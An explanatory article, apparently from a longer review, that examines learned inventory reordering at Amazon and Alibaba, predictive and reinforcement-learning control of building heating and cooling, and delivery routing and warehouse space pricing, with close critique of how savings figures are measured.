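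| 3 | Partial and split | +3.3% | No clear change | +1.8% | +2.7% |

Trial 1 is the 2022 trial, although the two papers give slightly different figures for the fall in stock. Orders rose 31% even though sales were flat and stock fell, so much of what the policy ordered probably never arrived. The newer simulator tries to predict this kind of behaviour. In trial 2 the extra reward came with 11% more stock, and the published reward formula subtracts the cost of buying goods but not the cost of the space to store them. Trial 3 is a fairer comparison because the researchers chose a policy they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system.

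A warehouse can receive only so many boxes a week, and a policy that orders each product separately takes no account of this. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) adds a second network that forecasts a price for scarce capacity. The ordering policy then treats each unit as more expensive in busy weeks and orders less. The evidence for that design came only from replays. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, compared a replay simulator with two real deployments: a year-long randomised one with about 20,000 products, and a three-month one with about 100,000. They measured how closely the simulator matched what happened when it was given the real demand and lead times, but don't report profits.

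The simulation matched total deliveries well but individual orders poorly. Its weekly totals for arriving goods were off by an average of 13.2% in the longer deployment and 11.8% in the other. For individual products in the longer deployment, it accounted for 92% of the variation in sales and 81% of the variation in stock, but only 24% of the variation in order quantities. A manager could use it to plan staffing at the loading bay, but not to predict next week's order for a single product.

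Even so, Wang and colleagues found it useful for forecasting deliveries under a policy that the company had never run. A forecaster trained on simulated arrivals under the new policy had lower errors than one trained on real arrivals under earlier policies, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in one deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 in the other.

### How Alibaba shaped its network

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published deployment of learned reordering, at Tmall, an online retail platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had used reinforcement learning on part of its range since 2020, and had compared an earlier system with its human buyers. That system needed separate models for groups of similar products, such as bestsellers and slow sellers, and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them. Training was also sensitive to hyperparameters, the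 settings fixed before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment. Testing one combination of settings on Alibaba's data took about 24 hours.

DeepStock reduces this difficulty by changing what the network's output means. In an unmodified system, the output is the order itself. One of DeepStock's two changes makes the output a base-stock level, from which a fixed formula subtracts the stock on hand and on order. The network no longer has to learn that a full warehouse needs a smaller order. The other change makes the network output five weights, which the software multiplies by recent sales, longer-term sales, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant. Together they give

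$$\text{order} = \max\left(w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_5 f_5 - \text{stock on hand and on order},\ 0\right)$$

where the $w$ are the weights and the $f$ are the five quantities.

For an invented product, the four daily sales and forecast figures are 22, 20, 24 and 20, and the constant is 1. If the network outputs weights of 1, 0.5, 2.5, 1 and 3, the target is 22 + 10 + 60 + 20 + 3 = 115. With 70 units on hand and on order, the software orders 45. For a product that sells a hundred times as much, the same weights give a target of about 11,200. One network can therefore handle products that sell 10 or 10,000 a week, because the demand figures supply the scale and the network only has to learn the proportions.

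The base-stock formula also speeds up training. It keeps the simulated stock within a narrow range, so similar situations recur often and the training program can estimate their value sooner. Xie and colleagues tested two standard training methods, DDPG and PPO, on artificial demand. The formula reduced the number of combinations of settings they had to try before each method beat the differentiable simulator, from 17 to 11 for DDPG and from 32 to 7 for PPO.

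On Alibaba's past data, DDPG without either formula left products out of stock on 10 percentage points more days than DDPG with both, and held about six more days' worth of stock. The best version of the differentiable simulator had 2.2 points more stockouts than DDPG with both formulas, but held 2.8 days less stock. Xie and colleagues prefer their own method because Alibaba treats one point of stockouts as equal to about two days of stock. A company that valued a point at less than about 1.3 days would choose the simulator.

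Neither formula limits what the network can do. Xie and colleagues state that a network could in principle learn to undo the formulas, although Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, describes the models as forced to respect basic inventory logic. If a network outputs a target of a million units, it will still order nearly a million unless a separate cap limits the order.

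### The results on Tmall

Alibaba judges its ordering by stockout rate, the share of days that end with a product out of stock, and turnover time, the average stock divided by average daily sales. A product that averages 300 units in stock and sells 20 a day has a turnover time of 15 days. The company uses these measures instead of $p$ and $h$ because it can't easily put a price on missed sales it never observes.

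In July 2024 Alibaba gave the new policy 10% of its imported products. It measured the effect with a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (change in the pilot products) − (change in the other imported products)

Turnover time fell by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83%, presumably percentage points. But the company had picked those products because they were in trouble and had plenty of room to improve. If one bad order leaves a product with three months of stock, some of it will sell off whichever software does the ordering. Subtracting the change in the other 90% doesn't remove this effect, because those products weren't doing unusually badly when the pilot began. Xie and colleagues themselves call the products "cherry-picked" and give no margin of error.

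In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. That left too few products under the old system to compare the two directly, so the company simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the real delivery times and ordering intervals. Turnover time was about one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Domestic products gained more partly because the old software used a cruder method for them. Among domestic products, turnover time fell by about four days for the fastest sellers and by less than one day for the slowest.

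For imported products, the gain fell from nine and a half days in the pilot to about one day in the full rollout. The two comparisons used different methods, but most of the drop is probably due to how Alibaba chose the pilot products.

Alibaba estimated its saving by comparing a real system with a simulated one, so errors in the simulator could account for it. The company assumed average stock worth 5 billion yuan and estimated a reduction of 350 million, or 7%. In Amazon's randomised deployment, Wang and colleagues found that real stock matched simulated stock best after multiplying the simulated figure by about 0.9, which suggests the simulated figure was too high. If Alibaba's simulator had the same error, a real system would appear to hold about 10% less stock than an identical simulated one, which is more than the estimated saving. The error could also go the other way, in which case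 the real saving would be larger, but Xie and colleagues don't report testing the simulator against real stock. Alibaba could have simulated the new policy for April as well, so that any errors in the simulator affected both sides of the comparison.

Random assignment would have been a better test. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) argues for it because simulators rely on assumptions about what customers do when a product runs out. A company can assign each product to the old or new policy for the whole trial, or use a switchback design, in which all products alternate between the two. Both designs have flaws. If the new policy lets one brand of kettle run out, some customers will buy a brand still under the old policy, which makes the old policy look better. In a switchback trial, each policy starts with the stock left over from the other. But both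 designs measure what real customers did, which is why Amazon's smaller trials are stronger evidence than Alibaba's rollout.

Xie and colleagues also report that turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter in July and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. This shows that the policy kept working after Alibaba retrained it, which the company aims to do about every six weeks. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the policy helped, since the product range and suppliers may have changed in a year. By October 2025 the policy was ordering stock for all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations that Alibaba manages on Tmall.

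Alibaba puts the annual saving in the cost of capital at 13.3 million yuan, which Columbia Business School converts to over $1.8 million. That is modest for a system of that size. The figure may be too low because it leaves out storage and markdowns, but it also depends on the simulated comparison. The new model also replaced a set of models that scientists had to maintain separately, a benefit Xie and colleagues did not price. All of these results come from Alibaba's own data, and three of the seven authors work there. The code for the artificial tests is public.

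### Where learned reordering breaks down

Promotions are hard for a learned policy because each big one happens only once or twice a year. Alibaba trains on the most recent 90 days. A network trained on data from July to September receives notice of the November sales as an input, but it may have seen no similar event that shows how much they raise demand. In the earlier example, a two-day promotion that doubles demand needs 40 more units than usual. Software that reacts only when sales jump gets its delivery four days later, after the promotion has ended, and also gives the supplier an exaggerated picture of demand. Alibaba's published results don't test this, because Xie and colleagues chose July and August for their year-on-year comparison to avoid major promotions.

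Promotions can also break the assumption that makes replay possible. Suppose a shop cut the price of garden chairs last June because it had bought too many. The sales history shows high demand in June, and a replay uses that demand to test every policy, even one that would not have overbought and so would not have caused the price cut. Madeka and colleagues treat prices as outside the software's control because Amazon largely matches its competitors' prices. That assumption is weaker for a shop that sets its own prices.

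New products have no sales to learn from. In Alibaba's formula, the two terms that use past sales are zero for a product launched today, so the target depends on the forecasts and the constant. Amazon's 2022 system multiplied the network's output by average recent demand, or by one unit if average demand was lower than that. For a new product expected to sell 200 a week, the network would have had to output about 200 times its normal value. Both systems also use facts such as the product's category and price, which let them apply what they learned from similar products, but neither paper reports separate results for new products. A cautious retailer can let a buyer set the opening order and switch to the software after a few weeks of sales.

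Supplier failures can do more damage than demand that is hard to predict. If the lead time in the example varies with a standard deviation of one day, demand over the lead time becomes much less certain:

$$\sqrt{5 \times 6^2 + 20^2 \times 1^2} = 24.1$$

The standard deviation was 13.4 before, and the target for a fractile of 0.95 rises from 122 to 140. Alibaba trains its policy as if lead times were fixed. Xie and colleagues warn that such a policy may hold too little stock when lead times vary a lot, though they found the simpler model trained better and worked well enough in practice. A cancelled order causes more trouble. If a supplier cancels 41 units and nobody updates the system, the software keeps counting them as on their way and orders too little, as it does when goods are stolen.

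A network that has learned how a supplier normally behaves can also order the wrong amount when the supplier changes. If a supplier usually sends three-quarters of an order, a policy may learn to order 133 units when 100 are needed, which leaves 33 too many in a week when everything arrives. Andaz and colleagues tested their delivery model on orders up to 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted deliveries around the world, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a shock of that size.

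Perishable food changes the costs in the formula. A sandwich that costs £2, sells for £3 and goes in the bin at closing time has $p = 1$ and $h = 2$, so the critical fractile is one-third. If customers want 20 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6, the shop makes the most profit by stocking about 17, even though it will run out on roughly two days in three. A policy trained to avoid empty shelves would order more and throw more away.

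For food that lasts several days, the age of the stock also matters. If 30 of the 70 units in the earlier example expire tonight and customers want 20 today, at least 10 will go to waste, but the base-stock formula counts all 70. If customers reach to the back of the shelf for the freshest ones, the shop could lose all 30. A learned policy can take the age of each batch into account if the shop records it, but many tills don't because an ordinary barcode identifies the product and not its expiry date. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) applied Amazon's method to perishables and other classic problems, and found that it matched or beat established rules. They tested it in simulations with simplified demand, where the software always had the correct stock figures.

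## Heating and cooling buildings by occupancy and forecast

A room loses heat whenever it is warmer than the air outside, even if nobody is in it. Heating software saves energy mainly by letting empty rooms cool and warming them again before people come back. Rooms change temperature slowly, so the software has to act hours ahead.

### What a cooler room saves

Heat escapes at a rate proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 5 °C outside, lowering a room from 20 to 16 °C reduces that difference from 15 to 11 degrees, which cuts heat loss by 4/15, about 27%, once the temperature has settled. At −5 °C the same change saves the same amount of heat, but that is only 4/25 of the loss, or 16%.

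An office spends only part of the night at the lower temperature. Suppose the office from the earlier example, which loses 200 watts per degree of difference and needs 10 megajoules to warm by one degree, has weaker heating of 6.8 kilowatts. The last person leaves at 18:00 and the first arrives at 8:00. With the heating off, the office takes about 4 hours 20 minutes to cool to 16 °C. It warms by about 1.5 °C an hour, so the heating must start 2 hours 40 minutes before people arrive to regain the lost 4 °C. That leaves about seven hours at 16 °C.

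The office is at 20 °C at the start and end of the night, so the heating has to supply exactly as much heat as escapes. Holding 20 °C for those 14 hours takes 42 kilowatt-hours. Letting the office cool and then reheating it takes about 33.5, which saves 20%. Over the full 24 hours the saving is 12%, because the working day still needs 30 kilowatt-hours. A company selling the software could truthfully quote a saving of 27%, 20% or 12%.

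Letting a building cool overnight can raise the electricity bill if it has a heat pump. A heat pump might deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, but many have an electric backup heater that delivers only one and switches on when the pump can't keep up. At three to one, the 8.5 kilowatt-hours of heat saved overnight reduce electricity use by about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour of heat that comes from the backup heater instead of the pump uses an extra two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, so the saving disappears if the backup supplies more than about 4 of the 18 kilowatt-hours that the morning warm-up needs.

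### Schedules, sensors and predicted arrivals

Many buildings are heated and cooled on a fixed schedule, often for longer than needed. Small and medium-sized offices commonly have one heating and cooling unit for several rooms. Owners typically leave it on throughout opening hours to guarantee enough air and warmth, according to *Occupancy-based Thermostat for Commercial Offices*, a project description from ETCC, where Californian utilities publish technology trials. Central software, known as a building automation system, could do better, but NIST's *AI-Optimized Building Controls* reports that 13% of US commercial buildings under 4,600 square metres have such a system, compared with 60% of larger buildings.

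Occupancy sensors let the software react when a room empties. Gunay, Nagy and colleagues note in *Using occupant-centric control for commercial HVAC systems* that building codes have already adopted basic forms of this. When someone walks back in, a room that warms by 1.5 °C an hour can't recover quickly from 16 °C. If people will put up with 20 minutes of mild chill, the software can let the room cool by only half a degree. Fans and dampers respond within minutes, so reacting to sensors suits ventilation and warm-air heating better than it suits a heavy building with radiators.

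The Californian trial that Volent and Vangilder describe controlled the air supply to individual rooms in this way. The evaluators alternated periods with the system on and off, then used regression to estimate a year's savings in typical weather. They estimated electricity savings of 38% for the university building and 9% for the small office, although the published totals for the university, 108,124 kilowatt-hours before and 68,859 after, work out at 36%. Part of the saving came from shutting equipment down earlier and starting it later, so a tighter schedule might have achieved some of it without any sensors. The office saved 443 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $66 at 15 US cents each, and each of its nine separately controlled areas needed sensors and airflow controls.

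*Human-in-the-loop Sensing and Control for Commercial Building Energy Efficiency and Occupant Comfort* describes a project that aimed to save about 10% of energy compared with a schedule, using sensing units that had less than $200 of parts and drew under 25 watts on average. The project team tested the system over three years in more than 20 rooms of six commercial buildings in Pittsburgh, and reports that it met or exceeded all its targets. A unit that drew the full 25 watts would use 219 kilowatt-hours a year, so two of them would use nearly all the energy that the small Californian office saved.

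Predicting arrivals solves the problem of slow warm-up. Learning thermostats for homes, for example, build a schedule from motion sensors and the times when people turn the dial. Heating a building for the average arrival time would leave people cold on about half of all days, so it should be warm earlier. If the owner of an office thinks that half an hour in the cold is nine times as bad as heating the empty office for half an hour, it should be warm by the time at which there is a 10% chance that somebody has already arrived. This is the same reasoning as the critical fractile for stock. If the software has recorded the first arrival on each of the past 20 Mondays, that time is the second-earliest of them. The software also needs a calendar, because past Mondays won't show that the next one is a public holiday.

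### Planning a day ahead

A predicted arrival time fixes when the room must be warm, but not the cheapest way to warm it. Model predictive control works that out from a heat model, a weather forecast and the price of electricity. In the Indiana house where Mulayim and colleagues ran their trial, the predictive controller searched every hour for the plan that minimised this cost over the next 24 hours:

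$$w_d \max_k u_k + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{24}\left(w_e\,u_k + w_c\,\left|T_k - T_k^{target}\right|\right)$$

Here $u_k$ is the heating's electric power in hour $k$, $T_k$ is the indoor temperature at the end of that hour, and $\Delta t$ is one hour. Every plan had to satisfy the heat model and keep the power within the equipment's limits, $u_{min} \le u_k \le u_{max}$.

The three prices convert energy, peak demand and comfort into dollars so the software can weigh them against each other. The energy price $w_e$ was $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and the price of the day's peak power, $w_d$, was $0.80 per kilowatt. If a rushed morning warm-up raised the peak from 4 to 9 kilowatts, it would add $4 to the plan's cost, about the price of 27 kilowatt-hours. The software would therefore tend to start earlier and heat more gently.

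Comfort has no market price, so the researchers had to give it a weight, $w_c$. Every 12 hours the software tried a range of values for $w_c$ and kept the lowest one at which a standard comfort formula predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. The researchers multiplied this weight by 1.1 in the daytime and by 0.2 at night, because with a high weight at night the software would have held the house at its night-time target of 18 °C instead of warming it before the target rose to 20 °C at six. The software then sent the thermostat the temperature it had planned for the next hour, rounded to the nearest half degree.

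This formula penalizes a cold room but does not forbid it. The approach is common, according to *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, a review of 104 studies in real buildings by Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025). Most of the predictive controllers they reviewed treated the equipment's limits as absolute, but many used penalties instead of strict temperature limits. A strict limit can leave the software with no valid plan, for example when a power cut has left a house at 15 °C and no plan can bring it to 20 °C within the hour.

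### Reinforcement learning from a simulator or from records

Reinforcement learning in an occupied building might take months of trial and error, and the mistakes could leave people cold. Khabbazi and colleagues report that the studies they reviewed normally trained the controller in a simulator before installing it. Building the simulator requires much of the modelling work that learning was meant to avoid.

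Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a policy that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified heat model of a real building, which is heated and cooled through its structure. In simulation, the policy controlled the temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The benefit was comfort, which an energy-saving percentage does not measure.

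In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. They had no simulator. A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning and releases the heat outdoors, often through cooling towers. The best settings change with demand. In one of their examples, running two chillers used more electricity than running one when the plant had to remove about 700 kilowatts of heat, but less at 2,800 kilowatts.

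Every five minutes the software read 50 measurements and generated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and whether it would break any of 24 limits, such as a maximum water temperature. The software discarded the combinations that might break a limit, allowing a margin where the networks' predictions differed, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the plant went back to its existing rules if no safe combination remained.

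The old records were little help in choosing settings. Fixed rules had run the plant for almost a year and had often produced the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use accurately from conditions such as weather and cooling demand while ignoring the settings. Luo and colleagues found the problem when they had the networks predict the effect of a change, such as making the chilled water half a degree Fahrenheit warmer, and compared the predictions with what engineers expected. They then relied more on data from the days when the new software controlled the plant, even though each day yielded only about 300 records.

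Each trial lasted three months, with the new software and Trane's rules used on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The new software used about 13% less energy in the commercial building and 9% less on the campus. These figures are credible because engineers had tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines ran near full capacity and there was less to optimise, so a midsummer trial might show smaller savings. Luo and colleagues took the plant's compliance with the managers' limits as evidence that people stayed comfortable, which is weaker evidence than asking them.

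### Two controllers in one house

Mulayim and colleagues also worked without a simulator. Their learned controller first imitated a month of the house's thermostat records, then updated its settings every night using the day's results. The trial compared it with the predictive controller and a constant thermostat setting.

| | Constant setting | Predictive control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
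| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Electricity used on a similar cold day | 92.9 kWh | 85.0 kWh | 79.4 kWh |
| Saving, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Saving, adjusted for weather and indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. More than half of the learned controller's apparent saving came from keeping the house colder, which the occupants could have done at no cost by turning the thermostat down. The remaining 8% came from running the equipment more efficiently, for example by using the backup heater less. The difference between the two controllers is within the margin of error on both measures.

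Three things weaken the comparison. The learned controller ran in early 2025, two winters after the other two, and the house or its occupants' habits may have changed in between. Only 23 usable days remained for each new controller. The occupants' preferred schedule averaged 19.5 °C, slightly below the temperature under the constant setting, so an ordinary programmable thermostat might have achieved part of the saving.

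The cold start shows how hard it is to put a preference into a formula. The researchers priced discomfort at $3 for each degree below target per hour, while heating the house one degree less for an hour saved only a few cents of electricity. A controller that weighed those two amounts directly would hardly ever have let the house get cold. But this controller used the $3 only to adjust its internal weights, and its weight on temperature started close to zero. On the second day an occupant complained. The controller had by then begun to put more weight on comfort, but some of the other things it learned made no physical sense, and by the end of the month its model implied that sunshine cooled the house.

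Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the system in another house would take nine days of work for the predictive controller and six for the learned one. On the cold day in the table, the learned controller saved 13.5 kilowatt-hours, about $2 at the trial's price. Even if every day of a 150-day winter were that cold, it would save roughly $300 a year, so it would be slow to recover the cost of six days of an engineer's time.

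### Why savings figures disagree

Khabbazi and colleagues found 206 tests of predictive control and reinforcement learning in those 104 studies, and judged that 71% of the studies used methods that might give unreliable estimates of savings. They removed 54 tests that used a simulated baseline, 70 that mostly covered a small part of a building, 13 that lasted less than a week and 16 with incomplete reporting. In the remaining 53 tests, energy bills fell by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

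Those averages weight each test by its length. A one-week test that saved 60% and a 13-week test that saved 10% have a simple average of 35%, but a weighted average of about 14%. The review includes only published, peer-reviewed work, and a trial that saved nothing is probably less likely to reach a journal. It also leaves out simpler methods, so its averages don't apply to occupancy sensors or learning thermostats. Three people who wrote the review also worked on the Indiana trial.

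Measured savings often depend more on the baseline than on the software. On the invented day above, constant heating takes 72 kilowatt-hours and a sensible schedule takes 63.5. Software that heats the building with 54 saves 25% against constant heating but 15% against the schedule. When the baseline is a badly run building, most of the measured saving reflects its poor operation. NIST suggests comparing new software with Guideline 36, a published set of high-performance control rules for commercial buildings.

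Some researchers simulate the old controller's energy use instead of running it during the trial. If the old controller would have used 100 units and the new software uses 85, the true saving is 15%. The calculated saving rises to 23% if the simulation overstates the old controller's use by 10%, and falls to 6% if it understates it by 10%. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that errors of this size are common, and that researchers who adjust a simulation by hand may unconsciously favour a flattering result. Other studies simulate both controllers, so they don't measure any actual energy use. Stanford Sustainability Accelerator's *A smart design-based system for efficient and adaptive air conditioning* reports savings of up to 60% from simulations of a system that is only now moving to tests in real buildings.

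Measuring part of a building causes a less obvious error, which Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out exactly. Suppose a room loses 45 watts to the outdoors and 90 watts to its neighbours for each degree of difference. If new software lowers the room by one degree, the room's own heating falls by 135 watts. But the neighbouring rooms now lose 90 watts to it, and their heating has to replace them. The building saves only 45 watts, a third of what the room's meter shows. In general, if the price of heat changes slowly,

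$$\frac{\text{overstatement}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\text{heat flow to neighbouring rooms, per degree}}{\text{heat flow to the outdoors, per degree}}$$

In a simulation of five days of severe cold in Indiana, heating the controlled quarter of a building appeared to cost $1.83 less, an 18% saving. Heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the real saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the whole building's bill. For a room with no outside wall, the true saving is zero, whatever its meter shows. In commercial field trials, reported energy savings averaged 27% when part of a building was controlled and 13% when the whole building was.

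The same heat flow can distort a trial that compares units in the same building. In a design that ETCC describes, half of the heating and cooling units in each office building get occupancy-based thermostats and the other half serve as the comparison, so both groups are exposed to the same weather. But if treated rooms adjoin comparison rooms, heat leaking between them lowers energy use in one group and raises it in the other, so the difference between the groups counts the leak twice.

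Weather alone can produce a large saving. If the outdoor average is 0 °C in the baseline month and 4 °C in the trial month, a building at 20 °C needs a fifth less heat with no new software. Researchers correct for this by comparing energy use at equal outdoor temperatures, or by alternating between the old and new controllers during the trial, as in California and in the chiller trials.

Short trials can also overstate savings because buildings store heat. If the example office ends a one-day trial 2 °C colder than it began, its walls and furniture have released about 5.6 kilowatt-hours of heat, which looks like a saving of nearly 8%. The old controller then has to replace that heat. Over a 30-day trial, the same error is about 0.3%. Home trials shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer ones.

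Vendors usually give even less information about their figures. Volent and Vangilder repeat a claim by the software company KenergyAI that it cut electricity use by 15% and gas use by 35% at a Californian university building and recovered the cost in three months, but they warn that such figures come mainly from marketing material and have not been independently verified. Only 9% of the academic studies in the 2025 review gave a margin of error for their savings, and only 13 of the 104 discussed the cost or difficulty of installing and running the system. One of the 13 described a home installation that took 190 engineer-days, 40 of which would be needed again for every new house.

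### Cold rooms and stale air

Most savings figures don't reflect how the change affected occupants, and temperature readings only partly capture it. Two of the three complaints in Indiana came when the house was at 18 °C, the night-time temperature the occupants had asked for. The comfort formula in that trial used air temperature and fixed assumptions about clothing and activity, so it couldn't account for someone who was ill or sitting in a draught. ETCC's trial design includes a survey of employees, which costs little compared with the metering.

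Cold is most dangerous for babies, older people and those with heart or lung disease. Motion sensors add to the risk because they miss people who are sitting or lying still, who also produce the least body heat. If the software wrongly turns off the heating in the example office, the temperature falls by only about 1 °C in the first hour, so people may not notice at first. After four hours it is close to 16 °C, and it takes another 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Setting a minimum temperature even for rooms the software classifies as empty limits the harm.

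People are less likely to notice stale air than cold, partly because they get used to it. The occupancy-based thermostats that ETCC describes can reduce ventilation as well as heating when they detect an empty zone, so one wrong reading affects both. In the earlier example, 40 litres of fresh air a second kept a 60-cubic-metre room with three people in it at about 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the software wrongly classes the room as empty and cuts the flow to 5 litres a second, each person's share falls from 13 litres a second to less than 2. Carbon dioxide reaches about 1,500 parts per million after an hour and 2,000 after two. Anything else the occupants breathe out, including viruses, builds up in the same way.

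The rising carbon dioxide level also shows that the room is occupied. In this room it climbs by about 130 parts per million in the first ten minutes, which would not happen if the room were empty, so software that reads a carbon dioxide sensor as well as a motion sensor can restore the airflow before the air gets much worse. With only a motion sensor, the software would leave the airflow low until somebody moved enough to trigger it.

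## Routing, loading and warehouse capacity

Software moves goods mostly by instructing drivers, hauliers and warehouse staff, who can deviate from the instructions and often have information that it lacks. Goods also share limited space in vans, on loading docks and on shelves, so a decision about one order affects the others.

### Planning two vans' routes

The vehicle-routing problem asks for the cheapest set of routes that serves every customer. Dantzig and Ramser formalised it in 1959, according to *Reward-Density Heuristic for Dynamic Multi-Vehicle Routing* (2026). The software minimises

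$$\sum_{v}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ijv}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of driving from stop $i$ to stop $j$, and $x_{ijv}$ is 1 if van $v$ makes that trip and 0 if it doesn't. Every stop gets one visit, and no van carries more than it can hold. Many customers also set a time window, so a van must reach stop $i$ at a time $t_i$ between $a_i$ and $b_i$. If it then drives to stop $j$,

$$t_j \ge t_i + s_i + d_{ij}$$

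where $s_i$ is the unloading time and $d_{ij}$ the driving time.

In an invented example, two vans hold 8 pallets each and leave a depot at 8:00. Unloading takes 10 minutes.

| Stop | Pallets | Drive from depot | Accepts deliveries until | Planned arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 min | 10:00 | 8:20, van 1 |
| B | 3 | 30 min | 9:00 | 8:45, van 1 |
| C | 5 | 25 min | 12:00 | 8:25, van 2 |
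| D | 3 | 30 min | 12:00 | 8:50, van 2 |

No van can hold three of these orders, and A and C together are one pallet too many, which leaves two ways to pair the stops. Pairing A with B and C with D takes 135 minutes of driving in total, because the stops in each pair are 15 minutes apart. Pairing A with D and B with C takes 200 minutes, because each van would have to cross town.

Van 1 reaches A at 8:20, but another lorry will occupy the loading dock until 8:50. If van 1 waits, it will leave A at 9:00 and reach B at 9:15, when B no longer accepts deliveries. The software plans again from the van's current position. If van 1 goes to B first, it arrives at 8:35, returns to A at 9:00 and is back at the depot by 9:30, with only five extra minutes of driving. Van 2 can't make the delivery to B because B's pallets are on van 1.

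The new plan may still fail because the formula leaves out the order in which the pallets were loaded. The depot loaded van 1 for a first stop at A, so A's four pallets are by the door with B's three behind them. Unless the van has a side door, the driver must move A's pallets to reach B's. The software would have had more options if the delay had come before loading. For example, if van 1 hadn't started that morning, van 2 could have taken A and B first and come back for C and D, which accept deliveries until noon.

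One van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, so planning software doesn't check them all. It usually starts with a reasonable plan, tries changes such as swapping two stops, and keeps the ones that help. *Reward-Density Heuristic for Dynamic Multi-Vehicle Routing* tests a faster rule for vehicles such as taxis and drones, whose jobs arrive during the day. The rule divides each job's reward by the time the job takes. A £12 job that takes 30 minutes earns 40 pence a minute and an £8 job that takes 15 minutes earns 53, so the vehicle takes the £8 job. In simulated drone fleets and on New York taxi data, the rule matched three established search methods with 100 to 1,000 times less planning time. A parcel company couldn't use the rule unchanged, because the company has promised to visit every address, including those that score badly.

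### Drivers who change the plan

Amazon's delivery drivers often deviate from the routes its software computes, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran a contest to find out what drivers knew that was missing from the software, and gave the teams routes that experienced drivers had followed. The organisers scored entries on 3,072 hidden routes by how closely each entry matched the drivers' order of stops, not by distance, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). That paper's entry identified regularities in the drivers' routes, such as the order in which they visited delivery zones, and added them as constraints to a standard route optimiser.

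Following such habits can add little travel time. In one Amazon example from *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), the quickest tour took 172 minutes of travel, Amazon's planned tour took 177, and a compromise close to Amazon's took 174.5. These figures leave out the time a driver spends looking for a parking space or the right door. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) tries to learn drivers' tacit knowledge of such things from past routes. But a program that matches experienced drivers' routes will copy their mistakes as well as their knowledge. A better test would give some drivers the learned routes and others the computed ones, and time both groups.

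Software can also put pressure on the people it directs. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), a study of food couriers in China, one courier said the planned route usually kept them within the time limit and made the work feel easier. But four couriers believed their average delivery time and on-time rate affected how many orders the software sent them, and the study's own data partly supported this. If they are right, a courier who slows down in heavy rain risks losing income. The pressure could grow if the software learns from past deliveries, because when couriers rush to meet a deadline, it may treat their time as achievable and set the next deadline accordingly.

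### Putting a price on warehouse space

A storage limit links the orders for every product in a warehouse, and a large retailer has too many products to decide all the orders together. The software can instead charge each product for the space it uses. In Amazon's research, a product's reward in week $t$ becomes

$$R_t^{\lambda} = R_t - \lambda_t\,v\,I_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $I_t$ is the number of units left at the end of the week, $v$ is the space each unit takes up, and $\lambda_t$ is the price of space. Once the price is fixed, the software can work out each product's order separately. If the total would overfill the warehouse, the software raises the price, and every order falls or stays the same. If there is space to spare, it lowers the price, to zero if necessary.

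Putting a price on space reduces each order by an amount that can be calculated from the critical fractile. Two invented products each sell 100 units on average between deliveries, with a standard deviation of 13.4. A surplus unit of either costs $h$ = £1, while a missing unit costs $p$ = £4 for the first product and £19 for the second. The price of space, $\lambda$, adds to the cost of a surplus unit, so if each unit takes up one unit of space, the fractile falls from $p/(p+h)$ to $p/(p+h+\lambda)$.

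| Price of space per leftover unit | Stock target, first product | Stock target, second product | Average units left over, both products |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 111 | 122 | 35 |
| £1 | 106 | 118 | 27 |
| £3 | 100 | 113 | 19 |

If the warehouse has room for 27 leftover units, the right price is £1 per leftover unit. The first product gives up more units than the second because running out of it costs less, which is what the owner would want. For a limit on receiving goods, the software charges for each unit that arrives instead.

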